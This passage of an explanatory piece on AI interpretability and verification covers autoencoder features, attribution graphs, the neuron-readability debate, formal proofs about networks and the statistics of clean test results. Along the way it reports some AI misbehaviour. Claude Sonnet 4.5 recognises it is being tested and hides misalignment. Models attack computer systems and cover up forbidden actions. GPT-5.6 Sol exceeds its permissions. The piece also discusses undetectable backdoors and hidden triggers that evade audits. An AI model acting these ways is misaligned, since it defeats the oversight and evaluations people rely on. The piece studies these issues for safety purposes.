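The penalty also makes the rebuilt activations always slightly too weak. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the loss is lowest when A has a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, because lowering the strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Newer designs reduce this effect, for instance by allowing a fixed number of features instead of applying a penalty, but they don't rebuild the activations perfectly.

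Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much these errors worsen a model's predictions. When researchers replaced the activations at one layer with the rebuilt version from one of the best autoencoders of the time, the language model usually predicted text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that many papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. The features a reviewer reads therefore describe a noticeably worse model than the one people use.

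Researchers must also choose how many features the autoencoder looks for. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* calls this number a "knob" for the resolution. A few features give a coarse view, and a larger set separates finer properties. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites a count of up to 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That count depends partly on the number the researchers chose, so a reviewer can't treat the features as a complete list of the model's parts.

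### Attribution graphs

A reviewer can't tell from a list of features how one leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, the method they used to find the model's two routes for addition.

The researchers begin by replacing the neurons in every layer with the 30 million features of a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the neurons' output from their input. They keep the attention half of each layer, but record which tokens it attended to when Claude processed the prompt and hold that pattern fixed. Because the transcoder's predictions are never exact, they also record the difference between its output and the neurons' real output at each point, and add this error back. The substitute then gives exactly the same answer as Claude for that one prompt.

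Fixing the attention pattern makes the influences easy to calculate. The effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by a constant, $w_{s \to t}$, so the total input to $t$ is a sum:

$$z_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{errors} + \text{constant}$$

The program works backwards from the answer, calculates these contributions for every active feature and discards the small ones. A researcher then groups similar features and names each group.

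For example, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to make "Austin" a more likely answer. A graph like this is a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

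The errors are the part of the calculation that the graph doesn't explain. Suppose the total in favour of "Austin" is 4, with 2 coming from Texas, 1.2 from capitals and 0.8 from the errors. A fifth of the influence then comes from something with no label. The graph also treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas" rather than another word.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A reviewer who reads the loan rule learns how it treats every applicant, but each graph covers a single prompt, so a graph about Dallas doesn't show what the model does when someone asks about explosives.

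### The argument that networks are already readable

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are both based on the assumption that researchers have to untangle a network before they can read it. In October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the need to look beyond individual neurons as the field's consensus. The same month, Cammarata argued in an essay that the field had misread its evidence and that neurons were mostly understandable.

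Cammarata helped build the original case for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. The neuron that responded to cats and cars detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

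The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata attributes to its design. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Across networks that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller ones had broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Under superposition, the smaller networks should instead have combined more unrelated things in the same neuron.

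Results for language models were similar. Neurons in newer models can output both positive and negative numbers, and Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. Researchers don't yet understand another 2% to 4%. By contrast, in 2023 Anthropic's raters couldn't form any hypothesis about the typical neuron in a small model, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

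The difference comes partly from better tools and partly from what researchers count as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, while Cammarata, who had followed it through training, sees one job with offshoots. Another neuron, for the Titanic, also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories of other voyages. How many jobs it has depends on whether the researcher counts weak responses, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure changes with such choices.

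Other researchers quoted in the news report were divided on the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

### Measurements from both sides

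Three further studies put numbers on the dispute, and each measured something different.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up the essay, on which Cammarata also worked, by studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the team kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% in this way raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

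They also had AI agents write a short description of what makes a neuron fire, then tested the descriptions. Another model used them to distinguish random text from passages in which the neuron fired, and was right 95% of the time. The researchers then switched a neuron off and put in activations that a model had guessed from the description alone. For strong activations, these repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though the team accepts that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

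*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron's effects as well as its causes. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the list that passes from layer to layer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although its causes alone make it look polysemantic. An automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

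*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reversed the Tigges experiment by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each of 23 open-weight models had to keep for a token. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which don't divide their neurons into experts.

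| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also qualified the 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues, who had left alone a shared expert that processes every token. When that expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the Tigges rule. If the experimenter ranks all the active neurons together, 12% is enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group found that much of the neurons' apparent neatness came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues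 used.

### Why the findings don't contradict each other

Cammarata counts the jobs a neuron does across many texts. Shone and Dunlap count the concepts it contributes at one moment, Tigges and colleagues measure how much a model relies on weak activations, and inneratom-ai counts the neurons the model needs. Nearly all of a model's neurons can each do one describable thing, and the model can still use 286,000 of them to choose one token. A ten-million-line program is similar, since every line may be clear on its own.

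Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as many neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. Their result supports Cammarata's claim that researchers can often skip untangling neurons into features, but the circuits are still too large for a person to read.

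Superposition may also exist in one part of a network and not another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. The residual stream has to carry everything later layers need, so the pressure to compress is much greater there. Linsefors argues that if neurons also stored overlapping features, interference would build up until it drowned out the signal. This belief is based on small models and theory, but it would explain why neurons look clean while the activations passed between layers still look tangled.

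The evidence for readable neurons comes mostly from Goodfire, whose researchers wrote both the essay and the follow-up. Shone and Dunlap worked on a fellowship programme at Anthropic and used other models, which makes the general finding more credible. The 90% estimate is preliminary, and the inneratom-ai group plans a labelling study to test it directly.

### From named parts to an audit

Even if every neuron had an accurate name, a reviewer would still have to work out what the neurons do together. From accurate names for the two neurons in the exclusive-or network, for instance, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the network computes exclusive-or or ordinary "or", because that depends on the last parameter. This is easy to check with two neurons, but 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs, and Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

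Engineers normally find out what a part does by removing it and watching what breaks. In a language model, other parts often compensate for the removed one, which researchers call self-repair. This test can therefore make an important neuron look useless.

Rare inputs are even harder to study, and auditors usually care about them most. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A researcher who looked at too little text would have labelled it "Colorado". A hidden trigger in a poisoned model could appear in text far less often than tornadoes do. Testingthewaters points out that all such results depend on which texts the researchers used, and asks for tests on gibberish, on prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, and on tokens that make models behave strangely.

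Averages can also hide rare failures. If a model's average loss is 2, a 2.9% rise adds only 0.058. That rise could come entirely from one token in every 100, with the loss on that token going up by 5.8 and the other 99 unaffected. The model would then give the correct token a probability about 330 times smaller than before. Tigges and colleagues didn't report such a pattern, but their average doesn't rule it out, and an auditor looking for one dangerous behaviour would want to know what the discarded activations do on those rare tokens.

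Accurate descriptions are also less useful for prediction than they sound. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and a model uses the neuron's description to predict when it fires. The model is wrong on 5% of the passages where the neuron fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the model will correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so about 98% of its flags will be wrong.

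An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. Researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found apparent brain activity related to emotion because their statistics didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research has the same problem. They cite work in which several methods, including sparse autoencoders, gave plausible explanations of untrained networks with random parameters. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

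An auditor of a neural network can't tell when the search is complete, as a code reviewer can on reaching the last line. If researchers don't understand 2% to 4% of the two million poles in a model with a million neurons, that leaves 40,000 to 80,000 poles, any of which might take part in the behaviour the auditor is looking for. If the auditor uses a sparse autoencoder, a larger one might still find another important feature. A search inside the network can therefore give good evidence that a fault exists, but an auditor who finds nothing can't show that nothing was missed.

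### Why two leading teams changed their aims

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team is headed by Nanda, who had led the work on the network that adds on a dial. He had said in an interview a few months earlier, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that there was no realistic path to the robust guarantees some people wanted.

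The team was disappointed with progress in the field, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to reduce their error, but saw no sign that the error would go away and did not know how to interpret a partial improvement. The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a detector built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

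A success at Anthropic also gave Google DeepMind's team a reason to change its approach. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured a misalignment rate of 0% on its existing tests, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Finding the direction took only one pair of contrasting prompts and a very incomplete understanding of the model. Google DeepMind's team concluded that researchers should choose a concrete task, try the simplest method first, and judge methods by results.

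Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey mostly cites urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Claude and other models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Part of the team's new work uses tools that put activations into words, such as the one Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

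### The case for carrying on

Google DeepMind's researchers say they can't rule out success for the more ambitious programme and don't want everyone to abandon it. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thinks they have drawn the wrong lesson, arguing that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its applications. Another, sceptical of the field for years, replied that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

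*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that when researchers have to beat simpler methods on a practical task, the projects with the best scores survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The essay's example is tools that describe activations in words. These tools can invent an explanation, and a user can't trace which part of the activations produced it.

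Cammarata argues that the ambitious programme now takes less work. If researchers can read neurons directly, they don't need a second network to stand in for the first, and the error that discouraged Google DeepMind's team no longer arises in the same form. AI agents can run large numbers of experiments on individual neurons. Other researchers are trying to divide up a network's parameters instead of its activations, as in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), or to design transformers that are easier to interpret from the start. Google DeepMind's team sees progress on such designs but no sign that they will become efficient enough for the largest models.

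Neurons have had mixed results on the practical tasks that Google DeepMind's team recommends. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text in open-weight models. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, where the auditor could compare each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning.

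## What can be proved about a network mathematically

A mathematical proof can rule out faults that a search inside a network might miss, because it also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. If $f$ is the network, $X$ the set of inputs and $P$ the property, the task is to prove that

$$P(f(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in X$$

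or else to find a counterexample, an input in $X$ for which $P$ fails. Programs called verifiers attempt this automatically. They work well on some networks, but the cost can grow explosively with size, and for a chatbot nobody knows how to write down the $P$ that matters most.

### A proof for two neurons

The exclusive-or network is small enough to verify by hand:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1) \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

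Suppose the network's inputs come from worn switches, so that "on" can be any value from 0.9 to 1.1 and "off" any value from −0.1 to 0.1. An output above 0.5 counts as "true". We want to prove that the output is "true" whenever the first switch is on and the second is off. No tester could try all these inputs, because there are infinitely many.

The simplest method carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so $h_1$ does too, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2. This method puts the lowest possible output at 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the proof fails.

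The network is fine, though. To reach 0.4, the sum would have to be 0.8 for $h_1$ and 1.2 for $h_2$ at the same time. The method lost track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same sum. We can recover it by splitting the problem in two:

- If the sum is at most 1, $h_2$ is off and $y$ equals the sum, which lies between 0.8 and 1.
- If the sum is at least 1, $h_2$ is on and $y$ equals 2 minus the sum, which also lies between 0.8 and 1.

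The output is therefore never below 0.8, which completes the proof. If the switches had been accurate to within 0.05, the simple method would have been enough, because its lower bound would have been 0.7. Modern verifiers combine the same two steps, computing quick bounds first and splitting only where those bounds are too loose.

### Why the cost explodes

A neuron of this kind is either off, when it outputs zero, or on, when it passes its total through unchanged. Once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, which standard methods can handle exactly. But each neuron doubles the number of possible on/off patterns, so $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

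*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks of exactly this size, from a set of 45 built for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network receives five numbers about the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advises whether to turn. Earlier verifiers for such networks had handled a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Katz and colleagues' program starts with a trial set of values that may break some of the on-or-off rules, then fixes the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to, and it could ignore many neurons. In the switch example, $h_1$ is on throughout the range, so we needed two cases instead of four. The team proved, for instance, that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

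Deciding whether a network can violate a given property is NP-complete in general, even for simple properties. Anyone with a counterexample can confirm it with one forward pass, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is at least as hard as many well-known problems that no known method solves quickly in every case.

This worst-case result gives good reason to expect that every verifier will be impractically slow on some networks, but it doesn't show that any particular network is hard or that proofs are impossible. In the 2026 verification competition, for example, one set of tests consisted of logic puzzles from an NP-complete family, with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, each rewritten as a network with one hidden layer. Four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles.

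### What verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did in the latest round of this yearly competition, on networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Its results varied greatly between kinds of network.

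| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same label for reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice across a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to a picture | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to a picture | 0 | 36 | 9 |
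| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after tiny changes to a picture | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first checked these properties of the aircraft networks, some checks took days and others never finished. Three verifiers now settle all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per property.

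A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning verifier settled every problem on VGG16 but left more than a third unsettled on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Attention multiplies activations together, so fixing which neurons are on no longer reduces the network to simple sums. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the transformer tests excluded images that a basic method could already verify.

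Most of these properties are also local. Each VGG16 proof covers only small changes to one photograph, so the 18 proofs guarantee nothing about any other photograph. The aircraft properties cover whole regions of possible flights, which is feasible partly because there are only five inputs.

A verifier is also software and can give wrong answers. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-place program and one from the winner. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any competitor, but those problems contain few known counterexamples, so they are a poor test for false proofs.

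Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that an answer very close to the boundary can change depending on which software runs the network. A proof about the parameters would not have prevented the 2025 fault in Claude's servers, in which a compiler mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

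### How far proofs reach into language models

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model is a transformer about 500 times as large as VGG16. Researchers have only begun to prove things about much smaller language models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 keeps the same next token when the numbers representing a prompt shift very slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. The certificates depend on a safety multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 produced some false certificates, while 450 checks across GPT-2 and a smaller model found none with a multiplier of 2. Because the multiplier was chosen by checking for false certificates, the guarantee is weaker than a proof.

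Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the separate networks that researchers use to read a model's features, to find out how far these networks can depart from the real layer when someone rewords the prompt. In their example, an auditor reading the features sees a request about culturing a pathogen and blocks it. After a synonym swap, the strongest features appear to be about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

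Ladner and Althoff treated each layer of GPT-2 separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". To cover many rewordings at once, they took the lists of numbers that represent a word's synonyms and included every point between them. They could then prove only loose limits on the error of an autoencoder used as a stand-in at a single layer, and the stand-ins became less faithful in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut its proven error limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive rewording. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next token after 21% of single-synonym swaps.

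### The property nobody can write down

Suppose a verifier could handle the largest language models in a second. Its user would still have to supply $P$.

Engineers can write $P$ for an aircraft in terms of distance and speed. People want a chatbot to be honest and harmless, but nobody has formally defined either property over all possible text. A definition of honesty would have to specify which sentences are true, what the model represents as true, and when leaving something out is deceptive. Harm depends on circumstances outside the text. For example, the same paragraph about drug doses can help a nurse and endanger someone in despair.

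In the competition, the sentence classifier comes closest to having a formal property of language. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with risky medical questions. Its designers took a sentence, generated misspellings and paraphrases, and used a language model to turn each variant into a point described by 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing these points. The property requires the classifier to label every point in the box correctly.

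The box approximates the set of sentences that mean the same thing. It can contain points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may never occur in practice. It can also leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated. The proof covers the 4,000-parameter classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. A chatbot whose classifier correctly spots the question "Are you human?" could still lie in its answer.

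Training a second network to recognise harmful text and using its output to define $P$ doesn't solve the problem. A successful proof would show only that the chatbot never writes anything the second network classifies as harmful. The second network's criteria for harm are encoded in its own parameters, which a reviewer can't interpret any more easily than the chatbot's.

Developers can state some useful properties exactly, such as "never print this password", but these are usually easier to enforce with ordinary code around the model, like the limit on payments. Formal verification of the network would be most valuable for properties that such code can't check, but nobody can state most of those exactly.

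### AI systems that write proofs

AI models have become good at writing software and proofs, which is already speeding up verification. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and the organisers marked none of its answers wrong. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

Other projects have AI models write the proofs. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a proof, and Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, either accepts it or returns the errors for another attempt. The theorem is locked, so the model can't replace it with an easier one. People can therefore rely on a proof from a model they don't trust. For chatbots, the difficulty is writing the right theorem in the first place. An AI model could draft a definition of honesty, but people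 would have to judge whether it captured what they meant.

Proof is more promising for ordinary programs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4, an operating system core that has a written specification. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes work on verifying the messaging app Signal and argues against assuming that people will deploy powerful networks directly. A developer could instead have a network write a program, prove the program correct and run only that program. This works when someone can specify the task and a program can do it, as with Astra's Breakout player in Python, but it offers little for open-ended conversation.

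### Shorter proofs through understanding

Verifiers usually treat a network as a series of calculations, without using knowledge of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such knowledge makes it easier to prove something about a network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no neurons, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

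There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the input would mean 64 times as many possible inputs.

The researchers then worked out the mechanism. The attention the network gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much as 40. The network then copies the number that got the most attention, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

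This knowledge made shorter proofs possible. One proof showed that if the network is right on certain related inputs with at most three different values, it must also be right on the full input, so a computer has far fewer cases to check. Even shorter proofs replaced the table of attention scores with a simple approximation and assumed that the remaining error always did the most damage possible.

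| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use the structure of the network and check groups of three values | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks in all three rows are equally accurate, and only the accuracy that the researchers could prove differs. The second proof needs about four million times less computing than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third lowers it far more, because the explanation behind it is only approximately true. Among proofs of similar length, those built on a more faithful explanation gave stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade explanations, because a vague or wrong one leads to a weak guarantee.

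The main obstacle was leftover noise. Suppose a calculation has 10,000 small errors, each up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are random, they mostly cancel and the total is around 1 at most. A proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to assume they could all have the same sign, which gives 100. Gross and colleagues found that in one of their proofs this worst-case assumption made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that for larger networks there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

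Even a good bound of this type concerns average accuracy, which can hide rare failures such as the response to a hidden trigger.

Finding the mechanism can also take a lot of computation. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible sets of neurons, and a researcher who wants the smallest set that reproduces some behaviour may have to search many of them. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2025 that many versions of this problem are intractable in the worst case, some even if an approximate answer is enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites their work and develops ways to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

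Researchers can avoid the worst-case computation by accepting weaker guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that estimates the connections between parts of a model. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined, so ten times as many locations take about 100 times as much. The method does not guarantee that the circuit it finds is the smallest or contains everything that matters.

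### What no program can decide

Under Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem concerns programs that may run for ever and use unlimited memory, but people sometimes cite it as proof that AI can't be verified.

Verification is decidable, however, for a fixed network with a limit on input length. The number of possible inputs is finite, and a forward pass always takes the same finite amount of computation for an input of a given length. A program that tested every input would therefore eventually finish with the right answer, though there are far too many inputs to do this in practice.

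Rice's theorem becomes relevant when a model works as an agent in an open-ended loop, writing files, running programs and reading the results. Suppose someone tells an agent to search the whole numbers for one with a certain property and to send an email if it finds one. To prove that the agent will never send the email, an auditor may have to prove that no such number exists. No general method can answer every such question.

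The theorem still allows proofs about particular agents, like those engineers write for particular programs. Developers can also make the question finite again by limiting the agent's steps and memory, although the number of cases may still be enormous. Or they can prove properties of the code around the model, for example that it blocks every email a person hasn't approved, whatever the model writes.

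*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a fault in certain kinds of model that no efficient method can detect, even with access to the parameters and training data.

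## How much a clean test result shows

Nobody can prove that a chatbot is honest or harmless, so developers run it on a sample of inputs and check what it does. This is statistical inference, like judging a batch of light bulbs by testing a few hundred. A tester can calculate how much a run of passes shows about the failure rate, but it shows very little about rare failures, and the calculation depends on assumptions that tests of language models often violate.

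### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability $1-p$, so it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of inputs cause a failure, ten tests will all pass about 90% of the time, so ten passes mean almost nothing. The same model would get through 300 tests without a failure only 4.9% of the time. Statisticians commonly rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. To find the limit, we set the probability to 0.05 and take logarithms:

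$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests with no failures. A single failure raises it to about $4.7/n$.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
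| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%. Even ten clean attempts would be enough to show an improvement, because a model with a 48% failure rate would pass all ten only about once in 700 tries. But showing that Astra's true rate is close to zero would take more attempts. By the bound above, the rate could still be as high as 6% after 50 clean attempts, or 0.3% after 1,000.

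Developers don't always publish the number of items in a test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, omitted this number for a test of made-up facts. Readers therefore can't calculate a margin of error for that test. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

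Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which another model probes Mythos in simulated situations. If a behaviour occurred in 0.01% of such sessions, the audit would miss it completely about two times in three. The audit is more likely to catch behaviour that the sessions deliberately provoke. Still, the company accepts that no feasible number of sessions could characterise the rarest behaviours well, and calls this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations".

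### The same arithmetic in aviation

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing to show that conventional software meets targets of between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ failures an hour. At the stricter target, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 340 years.

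Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, but this also takes too much testing to support such a low figure. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. This works only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would take another enormous test.

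Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that engineers could sometimes build a system with ultra-high reliability but more often could not demonstrate that they had. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that engineers can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

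Those engineers could also get evidence from reading the program, whereas the evidence about a large language model comes mostly from tests.

### When the tests differ from real use

The bound applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the tests. If 60 of 3,000 tests are in Swahili, the other 2,940 provide little evidence about how the model treats people who write in Swahili. Sixty clean results are consistent with a failure rate of 5% among those users, even though the bound for the whole set is 0.1%.

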